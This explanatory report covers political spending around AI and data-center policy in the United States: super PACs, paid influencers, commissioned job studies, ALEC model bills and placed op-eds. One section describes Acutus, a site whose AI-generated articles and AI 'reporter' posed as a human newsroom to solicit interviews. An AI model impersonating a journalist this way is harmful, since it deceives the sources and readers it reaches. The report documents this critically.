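In June 2026, OpenAI wrote that the Brockmans act in a personal capacity and that the company neither directs Leading the Future nor has visibility into its operations. A spokesperson told Wired that OpenAI had "not provided funding or any other support" to Leading the Future or Build American AI. No public filing contradicts the denial about funding.

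The denial of "any other support" is harder to accept. Lehane was among the people who gave advice on creating the network. *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*, from the AI policy news site Transformer, reports a belief in AI policy circles that he picked Josh Vlasto, one of the network's two leaders. Neither OpenAI nor Leading the Future denied that when Transformer asked. Lehane told Wired that he was not involved in day-to-day operations and had given no feedback since the launch. Leamer, the head of the nonprofit, then texted a Transformer reporter that four entities funded his project and "OpenAI is just one of them." He may have meant Brockman, in which case he did not make the distinction between Brockman and the company that OpenAI asks others to make.

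Officials may not distinguish Leading the Future from OpenAI. The newsletter Obsolete quotes Dave Kasten, an AI policy strategist in Washington, who says congressional offices routinely describe the network's positions as what OpenAI wants. Michael Page, a former OpenAI lawyer, asked publicly whether Lehane could shut the network down if he chose. Obsolete adds that nobody corrected him, but silence on social media does not establish much. The evidence supports calling the network a vehicle of OpenAI's president and several investors, which the company's chief political officer helped design, but it does not show that OpenAI paid for it.

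### Meta and the trade groups

Meta set up and publicly announced its own political committees for state races. The American Technology Excellence Project works across several states. Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across California, whose initials spell META, is the only one with a name that hints at the donor. Two more followed in 2026, Forge the Future for Texas Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Illinois Democrats. Meta planned to spend about $65 million in total, which would go much further in state races than in races for Congress. As with the Data Center Coalition's committee in Virginia, the donor is on record, but voters have to look it up.

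The trade associations are more familiar in statehouses. TechNet, Chamber of Progress and NetChoice publish lists of their corporate members or partners, but the lists do not show how much each company pays or which of them asked for a particular position. That matters more for AI bills than for tax breaks, because members disagree about AI bills. When an association testifies that "the industry" opposes a safety bill, a legislator cannot tell whether every member does. Engine's complaint about a patchwork of state rules applies better to broader AI laws than to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which exempt nearly all startups.

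### Groups that want stricter rules

Public First is the closest equivalent of Leading the Future on the other side. Two former members of Congress run it, Democrat Brad Carson and Republican Chris Stewart. Its nonprofit, Public First Action, is a 501(c)(4) like Build American AI and has affiliated super PACs for each party. Anthropic announced in February 2026 that it was giving Public First Action $20 million. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* reports that Anthropic was the group's only publicly known donor as of the spring. It also points out that Public First presents itself as fighting "Big Tech" while taking money from a company then worth $380 billion.

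Anthropic publicly announced its gift to Public First Action, but the rest of the group's budget is secret. A voter who sees an ad from one of its super PACs will probably learn neither fact. Calling the group a front for Anthropic would be a stretch without evidence that the company created or controls it, and the same is true of calling Leading the Future a front for OpenAI.

Anthropic may also gain from the rules it supports. David Sacks, President Trump's AI adviser, accused it in 2025 of using fear to win regulation that would hold back competitors. Expensive rules can protect large companies that already comply. But SB 53 exempts small developers and mostly requires large ones to publish documents that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were already publishing in some form, so it would be a poor way to shut out rivals. Anthropic has a stronger commercial interest in making its rivals bear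 costs it has already accepted.

The two networks also chose candidates differently. Irwin, who covered the early primaries in Texas and North Carolina for Transformer, found that Public First spent where its money might decide the result, while Leading the Future backed likely winners. Public First supported two candidates with no clear record on AI. A representative said both had expressed "strong views" in private, which voters had no way to check.

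Most groups that lobby for AI safety bills depend on a few philanthropies. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the largest funder of work on catastrophic AI risk, and most of its money comes from Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It has given millions of dollars to the Center for AI Safety, the charity connected with one of SB 1047's sponsors. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, so he had a financial interest in one of the companies the bill would have regulated. The Future of Life Institute got most of its money from a 2021 gift of cryptocurrency by Vitalik Buterin, a founder of Ethereum. The Omidyar Network, founded by eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, has funded Encode and the Tech Oversight Project, which campaigns against large technology companies.

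Much of this funding is easier to trace than Build American AI's, because Coefficient Giving publishes a database of its grants and the other two foundations publish information about theirs. But the recipients Encode and the Tech Oversight Project do not have to publish a complete list of donors, and a foundation's database will not show gifts from individuals. A legislator can usually find out that a foundation funds a safety group, but not always what share of the group's budget it provides.

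The Tech Oversight Project also worked on a New York bill to protect children from harmful chatbots, which Bores co-sponsored. It would bar chatbots from encouraging self-harm or simulating human relationships with minors. Both houses passed it unanimously in June 2026. According to The Tech Oversight Project's *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*, the bill was written by legislators, the attorney general and advocates, "not by the industry it regulates". Outside groups on both sides commonly help draft bills, and some write entire model bills for legislators to introduce.

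Other campaigns target the industry's political money. QuitGPT, which organizes a boycott of ChatGPT, says it has convened more than 50 groups, including the climate group Sunrise and the progressive network Indivisible, to ask politicians to refuse help from the super PAC Leading the Future. QuitGPT's *Bleeding the Future* lists some of these groups, but it also claims that "ChatGPT & Palantir" built the super PAC. The documented donors are an OpenAI executive and a Palantir co-founder, not the companies themselves.

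Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) puts giving by AI companies and their leaders before the midterms at more than $180 million. The center is a nonprofit that wants tighter limits on political money. Its total includes Anthropic's contributions, so part of the money supported regulation.

### Paid supporters and paid influencers

Build American AI described its list of more than 500,000 supporters as grassroots. Transformer found from Google and Meta data that the group had spent $500,000 to $600,000 by early March 2026 on ads that collected people's contact details. Leading the Future later said the list had close to a million people. Neither group's representatives addressed Transformer's questions.

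The ad purchase is well documented, and signatures collected through ads still count, but it is much less clear what the signers wanted. One ad said "Congress must act now", which someone worried about AI could read as a call for regulation. The group's template letter to legislators, however, asks them to "clear away unnecessary regulations." Carson, whose organization opposes the group, called the list "vaporware". The ads had 10 to 12 million views, so half a million names would mean about one sign-up for every 20 to 24 views. That is a remarkably high rate for online advertising, so some of the names may have come from elsewhere.

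The evidence that Build American AI paid for influencers is also strong, because an agency tried to recruit a journalist. Taylor Lorenz reported in Wired in May 2026 that marketing agencies were offering deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video about the threat from China's technology. A staff member at SM4, which was running the campaign for Build American AI, said the aim was to shift public debate by presenting China's progress in AI as a serious risk to Americans. The Tech Oversight Project's *OpenAI, Palantir, Andreessen Horowitz-Funded Dark Money Network Pushed Deceptive, Unethical Influencer Ad* (2026) emphasizes that the agencies approached "left-of-center" influencers and that the ads were undisclosed. Wired's reporting is enough to establish that the campaign existed, but not how many viewers changed their minds.

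A larger investigation from November 2026 relies more on inference. Model Republic's *Who paid right-wing influencers to promote Nvidia chip sales to China?* found more than 80 influencers on X who had probably received money to promote articles, most of them friendly to the AI industry. Model Republic is a publication of the Midas Project, a nonprofit that investigates AI companies. Its reporter noticed that the influencers' links passed through one tracking address before reaching the article. Many of the final addresses carried a tag naming Urban Legend, a marketing firm that pays creators per click or sign-up. The firm's old terms of service describe the same arrangement. He found at least two dozen AI campaigns, some defending Nvidia's chip sales to China.

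The tracking links are good evidence that Urban Legend ran the campaigns, but they do not identify its clients. Only one post disclosed that it was an ad and mentioned Build American AI. Other campaigns were connected to Innovation Council Action, a nonprofit linked to Sacks. Many of the articles attacked OpenAI and Anthropic as "woke". A network funded by OpenAI's president is unlikely to have paid for those attacks, so Urban Legend probably had several clients with different aims. Urban Legend declined to comment.

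Advocates of AI safety have also turned to influencers. Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work* mentions a "bootcamp" meant to help TikTok creators explain the risk of human extinction. Training creators differs from paying them per video, but viewers would want to know about either.

### The accounts called "Doomer"

The accusations about fake accounts are the most serious, but the evidence for them is less direct. In June 2026 Lorenz and Tyler Johnston, who runs the Midas Project, connected Build American AI to two anonymous accounts on X. One, "Doomers are dumb", mocked critics of AI. The other, "John Doomer", posed as a critic, and one of its posts paired an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". Figures in the super PAC network had blamed similar language for attacks on the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

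The Tech Oversight Project's newsletter says almost no one amplified the accounts' posts except Leading the Future's affiliates, including Vlasto, and the OpenAI executive Jason Kwon. Reposting the jokes doesn't show that Leading the Future was behind them, because people in a small political circle share each other's posts, and the same pattern would appear if a sympathizer ran the accounts unpaid. The newsletter's headline states as fact that Leading the Future funded "False-Flag Calls for Violence". Jackson and Totoni call the findings an allegation, which fits the evidence better. An operator's confession or a payment record would settle whether Leading the Future funded the accounts.

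Johnston had also reported that much of the engagement with Think Big's posts came from accounts posing as OnlyFans performers. Bots do seem to have shared the posts, but that doesn't show that Think Big arranged it. A consultant could have bought the bot activity without telling the client, a bot operator could have used political posts as camouflage, or an opponent could have done it to embarrass the group.

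### Acutus, the news site without reporters

In April 2026 Calvin received an email about an AI bill in Tennessee from "Michael Chen", who said he was a reporter for a site called The Wire by Acutus and offered only a written interview. Calvin forwarded the email to Johnston, who found no trace of such a reporter and examined the site in *The reporters at this news site are AI bots* (2026).

Acutus had published 94 articles since late December 2025, with no bylines or named editors. An AI detector classified 69 percent of them as fully machine-written and another 28 percent as partly so. The site's own code is better evidence, since detectors make mistakes. It contained a button marked "Generate Story Draft", a field for background that the AI should use, and references to an "AI interviewer". According to public data from the site, the median review took 44 seconds from the first correction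 to the last, and the site published 42 articles while its automated reviewer still rated them as needing revision. A Harvard Business School professor had answered the site's questions, believing that independent journalists ran it.

The claim that Acutus was an automated site posing as a newsroom is very well documented, but who ran it is an inference. Johnston pointed to Patrick Hynes, president of Novus Public Affairs, a Republican public relations firm. Hynes had written or shared two of the only four posts on X that linked to the site. The site also quoted him as a source and ran articles that suited his firm's clients. One of those clients was Targeted Victory, the consulting firm tied to Leading the Future. Futurism called this "not a smoking gun", which was fair at that stage. Only about 15 percent of the articles dealt with AI. Others favored drug makers, crypto companies and Republican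 Senate candidates, a mix that looks more like the work of a firm serving many clients than an operation the AI industry built for itself.

Leading the Future then said that it had not known of the Acutus platform, that a third-party vendor "used it without our knowledge", and that it had ended the vendor's contract. The statement confirms that a vendor paid by the super PAC used Acutus, but not that the super PAC ordered the articles or knew what the vendor was doing. The public cannot check the group's account unless it names the vendor and publishes the contract.

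The site probably reached few readers directly. But it called the clients of John Sherman, an AI safety advocate who also runs a video business, to ask whether they would keep working with him after remarks about burning down data centers. Such calls can do harm even if almost nobody reads the site. Other publishers could also reprint its articles for free, and the site was designed to be easy for AI systems to read, so its claims could spread without being attributed to it.

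### The push for federal preemption

Many of the industry's campaigns against state rules seek a federal law that would override those rules. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz lobbied for a ten-year ban on state AI laws, which the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip from the 2025 budget bill. That margin shows how unpopular a ban was without federal rules in return, even in a Congress that liked AI companies.

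Build American AI has continued to make this argument in its advertising, including an August 2026 ad with the line "When AI rules vary from state to state, innovation grinds to a halt." The group asks viewers to sign a letter to Congress demanding a national plan, and it praised the December 2025 executive order against state laws. Transformer found that neither the group nor its affiliates had given concrete details of the national standard they wanted. Someone who wants strict national rules could therefore sign the letter, and lobbyists could present that signature as support for having no rules.

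A more serious proposal came in June 2026, when Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill that would set federal rules and override state AI safety laws, including future ones. Altman met the House speaker, Mike Johnson, about it. The Tech Oversight Project objected that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling", since states could no longer set stricter rules than the federal government. The group also released a poll in which majorities in both sponsors' districts opposed such measures. Because the group was campaigning against the bill and had some choice over how the poll described it, the result is better evidence that the issue could hurt the sponsors than of what voters think about overriding state laws in general.

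Supporters of AI regulation disagreed about the draft federal bill. In *The best AI bill yet may not get far*, Hashim took it seriously as a possible trade of state powers for a federal law. But he expected it to fail because House Democrats did not want to give Republicans a win before the midterms and Republican leaders were reportedly skeptical. The disagreement is about what states would do if Congress did not restrict them. If most would only copy SB 53, giving up their powers for stronger federal rules could be a good trade. If some would pass stricter laws after a serious accident, the draft would have taken away the fastest response available.

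In *Is OpenAI changing its tune on AI laws?*, Hashim saw signs that OpenAI had become friendlier to state regulation, and suggested that Lehane might simply be "reading the room". If the change lasts, OpenAI could be supporting state laws while a network funded by its president campaigns to override them.

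## Where do the studies and model bills come from?

Campaigns over data centers and AI rules rely heavily on outside material, mainly job estimates from consultants and draft laws from think tanks. County commissioners and legislators often receive an estimate that names the consultant but not the client who paid for it, or a bill that doesn't name the group that wrote it.

### How a commissioned study travels

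The Data Center Coalition has paid PwC, the accounting and consulting firm, for three studies of the industry's economic contribution. The press release for the first, Data Center Coalition's *Data Centers Contribute $2.1 Trillion to US Economy, New PwC Study Finds* (2023), gave a total for the five years from 2017 through 2021. The highest single year was $486 billion. About three weeks later, the business news site Albany CEO ran an article with the same headline, *Data Centers Contribute $2.1 Trillion to US Economy, New PwC Study Finds* (2023), and a nearly identical opening paragraph. Both the release and the article disclosed that the coalition had commissioned the study.

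That disclosure often gets lost when others reuse the numbers. Correspondence in the City of Phoenix's file on a zoning change for data centers includes the 2023 study itself, PwC's *Economic, Environmental, and Social Impacts of Data Centers in the United States*. In April 2025 the coalition's president, Josh Levi, submitted written testimony to a US House hearing that used the second study's figures of $404 billion in labor income and $162.7 billion in taxes for 2023. The footnote credits PwC but omits that the coalition was the client. In July 2026, the agenda packet for a meeting of commissioners in Columbia County, Florida, included a page from the third study, PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2026), with the national job totals and PwC's name but not the coalition's. PwC names its client on the cover, which readers don't see when someone passes on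 only a page of results.

PwC also supplied figures that are easy to quote locally. Its appendix compares the industry's tax contribution in each state with spending on a public service. In Wyoming, for example, the industry's $37 million in state and local taxes would cover three-fourths of what the state spends on public libraries. That sum includes taxes paid by the industry's suppliers and by shops where workers spend their wages.

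### From 1 million jobs to 5.5 million

PwC estimated that 1,005,080 people worked directly in the US data center industry in 2024. It then added 4,490,020 "indirect and induced" jobs. Indirect jobs are at the industry's suppliers, such as a firm that maintains cooling equipment. Induced jobs depend on the spending of people who work for the industry or its suppliers, so they include some of the staff at the restaurants where those people eat. The employment multiplier is the total divided by the direct jobs:

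(1,005,080 + 4,490,020) ÷ 1,005,080 ≈ 5.5

Each direct job therefore goes with about 4.5 others. PwC calculated those other jobs with an input-output model in IMPLAN, a widely used software package, rather than counting them.

An input-output model starts from a table of what each industry buys from every other industry for each dollar of its own output. If A is that table, d is what final customers spend and x is each industry's total output, then x = Ax + d. Solving for x gives x = (I − A)⁻¹d, where I is the identity matrix. This equals the sum d + Ad + A²d + …, which adds up successive rounds of spending. The data center pays the utility, the utility buys gas, the gas company hires a trucking firm, and each round is smaller than the last. If 40 cents of each dollar were spent again in the next round, one dollar of spending would produce 1 ÷ (1 − 0.4), or about $1.67, of total output. To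 get the induced effects, the model treats households as one more industry, which sells labor and buys groceries. It then converts output into jobs using each industry's average number of jobs per dollar of output.

The method is standard, but it leaves out most of what a state would need to know before offering a subsidy. An electrician who wires a data center counts as a supported job even if he would otherwise have wired a hospital. The model holds prices fixed, so the total does not fall when a factory shrinks because electricians or electricity have become more expensive. A study of this kind cannot produce a negative number. PwC acknowledges that its results show activity the industry supported, "not activity newly created", and that the study does not assess policy.

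The study also does not compare the cost of tax breaks with the benefits. PwC's tax totals are net of incentives because they are based on what governments collected, but they don't show how much revenue governments gave up or what else that money could have bought. The study counts part-time jobs the same as full-time ones, as is normal in this kind of modeling. Inside Climate News points out that the study doesn't break down pay by type of job, and that the job total includes self-employed people and contractors who may not get health insurance or retirement plans.

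PwC's job total rose by about 781,000 from 2023 to 2024, while direct employment rose by 300. About 611,000 of the new jobs, or 78 percent, came from capital spending on building and equipping data centers. PwC counts all of those jobs as indirect or induced. Without capital spending, the multiplier drops from 5.5 to 3.8.

### Who counts as a data center worker?

PwC's *Economic Contributions of Data Centers in the United States* (2025) estimated that the industry had 603,900 direct jobs in 2023. PwC's 2026 study used a broader definition of the industry and put the figure for the same year at 1,004,780. The earlier study included every business in one federal industry code, 518210, which covers web hosting and data processing. The 2026 study added parts of neighboring IT industries that, in PwC's view, do the same work. Total jobs for 2023 barely changed, from 4.68 million to 4.71 million,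 so the multiplier, or total jobs per direct job, fell from 7.7 to 4.7. PwC had also updated its model and its estimates of capital spending, so the definition was not the only cause. Because the multiplier can fall by two-fifths without any change in the economy, it is a poor guide to what one more data center would bring.

Even the narrower definition is doubtful. The Virginia legislature's auditors, the Joint Legislative Audit and Review Commission (JLARC), examined the same code in *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). In 2016, only about 15 percent of the Virginians employed under it worked in data centers, with perhaps 2 to 5 percent more in closely related services. Most of the rest did other IT work, such as scanning documents or writing software. The code also misses many data center workers. Of those JLARC could identify, 59 percent were in other codes, mostly telecommunications. If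 the 15 and 59 percent shares held nationally, the 603,900 jobs would shrink to about 220,000. That is a rough estimate, since Virginia has an unusual number of federal IT contractors, but it suggests that PwC's 1 million is several times too high as a count of people who keep data centers running.

PwC's state figures suggest the same thing. For 2023, PwC reports 72,570 direct jobs in Florida and 47,870 in Virginia. Scott's Rockefeller Institute brief lists 107 data centers in Florida and 570 in Virginia, which would mean almost 700 workers per site in Florida and 84 in Virginia. It seems much more likely that many of the Florida jobs are in hosting and IT services, outside data centers. A county would not gain those jobs by approving a data center.

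The coalition told Inside Climate News that it paid for the study but did not dictate PwC's methods or findings, and no public evidence contradicts that. PwC mentions one request from its client, to show state results with and without jobs that depend on data centers in other states, which made the study more informative. But a sponsor can also influence results by choosing the question. The coalition hired PwC to quantify the industry's contribution, and finding out whether states should subsidize data centers would have required a different study.

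### What Virginia's auditors found

JLARC's study is the best comparison, because a legislature paid for it and it used the same software. JLARC hired economists at the University of Virginia's Weldon Cooper Center, who rejected IMPLAN's standard figures for the industry. Those figures put electricity at less than 1 percent of data centers' output, whereas operators say it is about 40 percent of running costs. They also put pay at 24 percent of output, against 15 percent in studies of the industry. Raising the electricity share alone cut the employment multiplier for operations by about a fifth.

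The economists estimated that the industry supports about 74,000 jobs a year in Virginia, based on average spending from fiscal 2021 through 2023. About 59,000 come from construction and equipment, and 15,000 from operations. JLARC noted that data centers would have to keep growing for the state to keep the same level of benefit. Most of the gain to Virginia comes from construction, which accounts for only about a fifth of the industry's capital investment. Another 68 percent goes to equipment, mostly bought from companies outside the state.

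| Study of Virginia | Sponsor or publisher | People who run data centers | All jobs supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| PwC, for 2023 | Data Center Coalition | 47,870 | 174,480, including effects of data centers in other states |
| Northern Virginia Technology Council, for 2023, as cited by Scott | Regional business group | 17,900 | 78,140 |
| JLARC, average for fiscal 2021–2023 | Virginia legislature | 4,400, or more than 8,000 with full-time contractors | 74,000 |

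The technology council's total is within 6 percent of the auditors', even though the council, where Levi used to run policy, represents businesses and could be expected to favor a high number. The council and the auditors still disagree about the number of permanent jobs, which a rural county would probably care about most.

JLARC's figures also show how much a multiplier depends on which jobs are counted as direct. Its economists count construction workers as direct jobs, so 39,483 of the 73,864 jobs are direct and the multiplier is about 1.9. If they had followed PwC and moved everything related to construction out of the direct category, the total would be the same, but only 4,373 jobs would be direct and the multiplier would be about 17.

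JLARC found that the tax exemption brings back 48 cents in state revenue for each dollar the state gives up, compared with an average of 41 cents for Virginia's incentives. The economists also modeled what would happen if the state spent the exemption money, an average of $573 million a year, on ordinary government services. That spending would support 5,134 jobs, about 69,000 fewer than the data center industry supports. But the comparison counts all of the industry's jobs, including those at data centers that would have come to Virginia anyway. JLARC considered it impossible to determine precisely how much the exemption affects companies' decisions, though the companies called it a key consideration. The cost has since grown to $1 billion in fiscal 2024, up from $685 million a year earlier, according to Virginia Business.

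Advocates quote this audit as readily as they quote PwC. When it was released, the Data Center Coalition cited the 74,000 jobs and wrote that the study continued to validate the effectiveness of the tax exemption. That is a generous interpretation, given the audit's figure of 48 cents on the dollar. A handout on a Minnesota House committee's website, *How do data centers benefit the state's economy?*, lists the 74,000 jobs as a single figure. Minnesota has far fewer data centers than Virginia and fewer local suppliers, so the figure is a poor guide to what it could expect. The Virginia agency that administers the exemption also called the 74,000 jobs "impressive" in its reply to the auditors.

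### A million dollars a job, or twelve thousand

Good Jobs First, which campaigns for more disclosure of business subsidies, calculates the public cost per permanent job. Its founder, Greg LeRoy, told Hurwitz (2026), in *Tech Industry Spends Millions To Repair Data Centers' Image Problem*, that his first major study of data centers, nine years earlier, found well over $1 million in state subsidies for every permanent job. He thinks the figure is "still very much in the ballpark" for today's larger facilities, though this is his impression rather than a new calculation.

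According to JLARC, data centers and their tenants saved $928.6 million in Virginia sales tax in fiscal 2023, and the industry added a little more than 800 permanent jobs that year. That is roughly $1.1 million per new job, close to LeRoy's figure. This comparison is unfavorable to the industry, because much of the tax saving went to new servers for buildings that already had staff. JLARC also found that every $1 million of exemption adds 84 jobs, or about $12,000 a job. That figure is much lower because it includes jobs in construction, at suppliers and at the restaurants where these workers eat, and counts jobs that last one year.

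Both subsidy figures can be right. The lower one suits a state official who wants to keep a large construction industry busy and expects the building to continue. A figure closer to LeRoy's suits a town that will get one data center, with about 18 months of construction and then perhaps 50 workers. Neither figure includes local property taxes, which can change the assessment. Loudoun County, for example, gets 31 percent of its local revenue from data centers.

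### Who wrote the "right to compute"?

Commissioned research gives legislators a reason to act, and a model bill gives them text that an outside organization wrote for use in many states. The best-known source of model bills is the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), whose members include state legislators, most of them conservative, as well as companies and nonprofits. The Taxpayers Protection Alliance describes the process as a drafter in *Taxing Bias* (2025). The alliance, whose directors include Nathan Leamer of Build American AI, wrote a bill to stop states from taxing AI unfavorably, and ALEC's public- and private-sector members voted to adopt it at their annual meeting in July 2025. Any legislator in ALEC could then introduce it in their own state.

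"Right to compute" laws took a less direct approach, declaring that owning and using computing technology is part of a person's constitutional rights to property and free expression. Courts usually uphold an economic regulation if the government had a rational basis for it. Under a right-to-compute law, the government must show that a restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard that few rules would easily meet.

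Montana passed the first right-to-compute law. According to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*, the bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in the state, and Senator Daniel Zolnikov sponsored it. Montana Free Press' *2025 Capitol Tracker* (2025) shows that he introduced it on January 24, 2025, and the governor signed it on April 16. R Street Institute's *'Right-to-Compute' Laws May Be Coming to Your State This Year* calls ALEC's model bill "essentially identical" to Montana's law.

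The central section of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) is a single 45-word sentence that appears word for word in ALEC's *Right to Compute Act*. The definitions of computational resources, government actions and government entity also match, as do the five opening "whereas" paragraphs, apart from a blank for the state's name. The main difference is that Montana requires operators of critical infrastructure run by AI to write a risk management policy, and ALEC's model has no such section.

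ALEC's definitions still list "ensuring that a critical infrastructure facility" run by AI "develops a risk management policy" as an example of a compelling interest. That line makes sense in Montana's law, where it refers to a duty set out a few paragraphs earlier. The final bill's title shows that legislators added this duty late, replacing a requirement for "shutdown capabilities". So ALEC probably copied the amended Montana bill, cut the section on risk, and left this line in by mistake. The state law appears to have come before the national model, though a private think tank was behind the state law.

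Other states have moved more slowly than Montana. The Local Solutions Support Center, which defends local authority against state preemption, found five right-to-compute measures in New Hampshire, Ohio, South Carolina and Virginia. Most were based on ALEC's model and some had identical language, according to its *State Legislatures Attempt to Restrict Local Governments from Regulating AI*. In *Support for New Hampshire HB 1124, Relative to the Right to Compute*, ALEC's lobbying arm, ALEC Action, urged New Hampshire to pass its bill, which would have made it the second state after Montana to enact a right-to-compute law. The bill went to interim study and did not become law, according to Citizens Count's *HB 1124 (2026)* (2026). Ohio's bill left a House committee with amendments in June 2026, almost a year after its introduction, according to FastDemocracy's *Enact the Ohio Right to Compute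 Act* (2025).

These laws could affect data centers as well as AI rules. The model bill covers any county, city or town ordinance or permit that restricts the use of computing "infrastructure". It lets governments act against common-law nuisances from data center buildings, which probably include loud cooling systems. It is much less clear whether the bill would allow a moratorium on buildings that nobody has yet proposed, and a court would have to decide.

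### How researchers find copied bills

Researchers identify copied bills with software that looks for long runs of shared wording. The largest such project is *Copy, Paste, Legislate* (2019), by USA Today, the Arizona Republic and the Center for Public Integrity. The two newspapers compared known model bills with nearly 1 million bills from the 50 states and Congress. They found more than 10,000 bills over eight years that were almost entirely copied from models, and more than 2,100 of those had become law. Nearly 2,900 bills came from ALEC's models, and more than 600 of them passed. The Center for Public Integrity instead searched for bills that shared phrases with each other and then traced some of the language to its origin, which can turn up models that no organization has published.

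In *Who Passes Business's "Model Bills"?* (2014), political scientist Alexander Hertel-Fernandez studied which legislators copy model bills. He obtained two archives of ALEC models that had not been available to researchers and used text analysis to find bills that drew on them. Legislators relied on ALEC most when they had little capacity to write bills on their own and when they already favored business. Montana's legislature fits the first condition, since it meets for only 90 days every two years.

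Text matching can show that two bills are related but not which came first. Software looking for copies of ALEC's right-to-compute model would flag Montana's act, which is probably the original. Text matching also finds shared wording that has nothing to do with outside groups. For example, it would find overlap between New York's RAISE Act and California's SB 53, because New York's legislators brought their bill close to California's in open negotiations. And it can miss a model bill that a legislator's staff has rewritten sentence by sentence, so 10,000 is probably an undercount of bills that began with an outside draft.

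### Who pays the think tanks?

Several think tanks promoted the right to compute after Montana passed its law. The James Madison Institute (2025) praised the law in its journal, and the State Policy Network, which connects free-market think tanks across the states, published *Right to compute explained*. Ohio's Buckeye Institute testified for that state's bill. Staff at these groups also write opinion articles. A legislator who hears from all of them may think experts broadly agree, even though the groups share a network and perhaps some donors.

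Think tank donors are hard to identify. Like other charities, think tanks report their large donors to the Internal Revenue Service but can leave the names out of the public copy. Some publish a list anyway. The Quincy Institute, itself a think tank, examined 50 leading American think tanks for *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025) and found that more than a third disclosed no donors. Even a published list rarely shows who paid for a particular paper. The PwC studies name the client on the cover, which makes them more open about their funding than much of what think tanks publish.

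Knowing who funded a study does not settle whether its findings are true. The technology council's total for Virginia was close to the auditors', and the problems with PwC's direct job count would be just as serious if a university had paid for it. Funding is more useful as a reason to check which question the sponsor asked, how the researchers defined the industry, and what they left out. PwC published enough of its method for outsiders to check all three. Outsiders cannot check a study when a sponsor commissions it, dislikes the result and never releases it.

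## How does an op-ed get placed, and what are readers told about its author?

An op-ed is an opinion article by someone outside a newspaper's staff. Few residents will read a PwC study or a model bill, but many will see an op-ed that cites one. The op-ed usually carries a line about its author, which may be all readers learn about who has a stake in the argument. They seldom find out that an interested organization was behind a placed op-ed, so it looks like the author's own opinion.

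### From a message to a newspaper page

A campaign first needs a claim that people will remember. American Edge, an advocacy group linked to Meta, bought five polls from the research firm Ipsos in 2020 and 2021, when Congress was considering antitrust bills against large technology companies. Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* reports that two former senators on American Edge's advisory board then wrote an op-ed citing one result, that 85 percent of voters agreed tech companies make products that improve our lives. A voter could agree with that and still want the companies broken up. In 2026, the memorable claim about data centers has often concerned water. Writers have compared the centers' water use to that of a golf course, a car wash and two and a half hamburger restaurants. The writers may share talking points or may simply read each other.

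Once a column is written, campaigns sometimes look for a resident or a doctor with no visible stake to sign it. In Arizona in 2021, consultants for an unnamed client had columns ready that warned the state's two senators against a bill to limit forced arbitration, but no local people to sign them. Radio Free (2021) reported that the consultants offered as much as $2,000 for help finding "normal, everyday" signers.

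Public relations firms sell op-ed writing and pitching as one service. About ten years ago, Keybridge Communications offered to write a column of 500 to 800 words and place it in at least one newspaper for $5,000, according to a service menu quoted by Undark. Regular letters to the editor cost $2,500 a month. FAIR, a left-leaning media watchdog, published a list of people Keybridge claimed as signatories, including a nursing dean and a chief executive. In *Public Relations Firm Claims to Have Ghost Written Thousands of Op-Eds*, Swanson quotes an employee who said the firm placed roughly 3,000 op-eds a year. At the menu price, 3,000 separate orders would bring in $15 million, a lot for what the employee called a "boutique" firm, so she was probably counting every newspaper that ran the same column.

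Syndication gives an op-ed more readers. *Data centers are being vilified left and right. Do they deserve it?* (Morabito, 2026) reached readers of the conservative site WorldNetDaily through Real Clear Wire, a service that distributes columns to other outlets. The page title credits "Jake Morabito, Real Clear Wire", so someone who reads only that could think he works for the wire service.

Others can then cite the column as evidence. On August 6, 2024, Fortune published a piece against California's SB 1047 by Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist. Three days later, the state's main business lobby quoted it at length in a news alert (CalChamber 2024). By the end of the month, Fortune (2024) reported that Nancy Pelosi and other members of Congress had sided with Li. A quotation in an alert or ad gets some of its authority from the publication that ran the column, but it rarely comes with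 a full description of the author.

### Four kinds of author

If Josh Levi signed a column as president of the Data Center Coalition, readers would know which industry he represented. Opponents of data centers also sign with their affiliations. Marcille-Kerslake (2026) argued in the Philadelphia Inquirer for a moratorium in Pennsylvania and signed as a senior organizer for Food and Water Watch. The group had brought more than 180 residents to the state capitol eight days earlier.

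Readers may also learn of an author's interest only at the end of an op-ed. Stevens (2026), in *Op-ed*, told readers of an Ohio news site that "outside influencers and well-funded campaigns" were driving the opposition to data centers. Only an editor's note at the end identifies him as executive director of the Van Wert Area Economic Development Corporation, which works to attract investment. He bases his claims about who funds the opponents on reports by the American Energy Institute and the Bitcoin Policy Institute, but does not say who funds the institutes.

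Think tank authors usually disclose their employer but not its donors. The Fort Worth Star-Telegram's *Don’t scapegoat data centers. Our economy needs them* identifies its author, Tom Giovanetti, as president of the Institute for Policy Innovation, "a free-market think tank in Dallas". Readers can guess his general outlook from that description but cannot tell whether any of the institute's donors build data centers, though nothing in the column suggests that any do.

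The author line on Li's (2024) Fortune column, *‘The Godmother of AI’ says California’s well-intended AI bill will harm*, described her as a computer scientist and did not mention her startup, World Labs. The company had raised $230 million by late September, according to Fortune's report on the bill's veto. An opinion piece in The Guardian objected that Li had not disclosed that Andreessen Horowitz, one of the bill's leading opponents, backed the company. Encode, a sponsor of the bill, reposted that piece on its website, so both sides reused friendly columns. Li's tie to World Labs was relevant because a startup with that much money could conceivably train a model above the bill's $100 million threshold. But no public evidence shows that the investors asked for the column or helped write it, and Li, a Stanford professor, had her own reasons to worry about academic research. The tie was poorly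 disclosed, but there is no good reason to call the column a placed op-ed.

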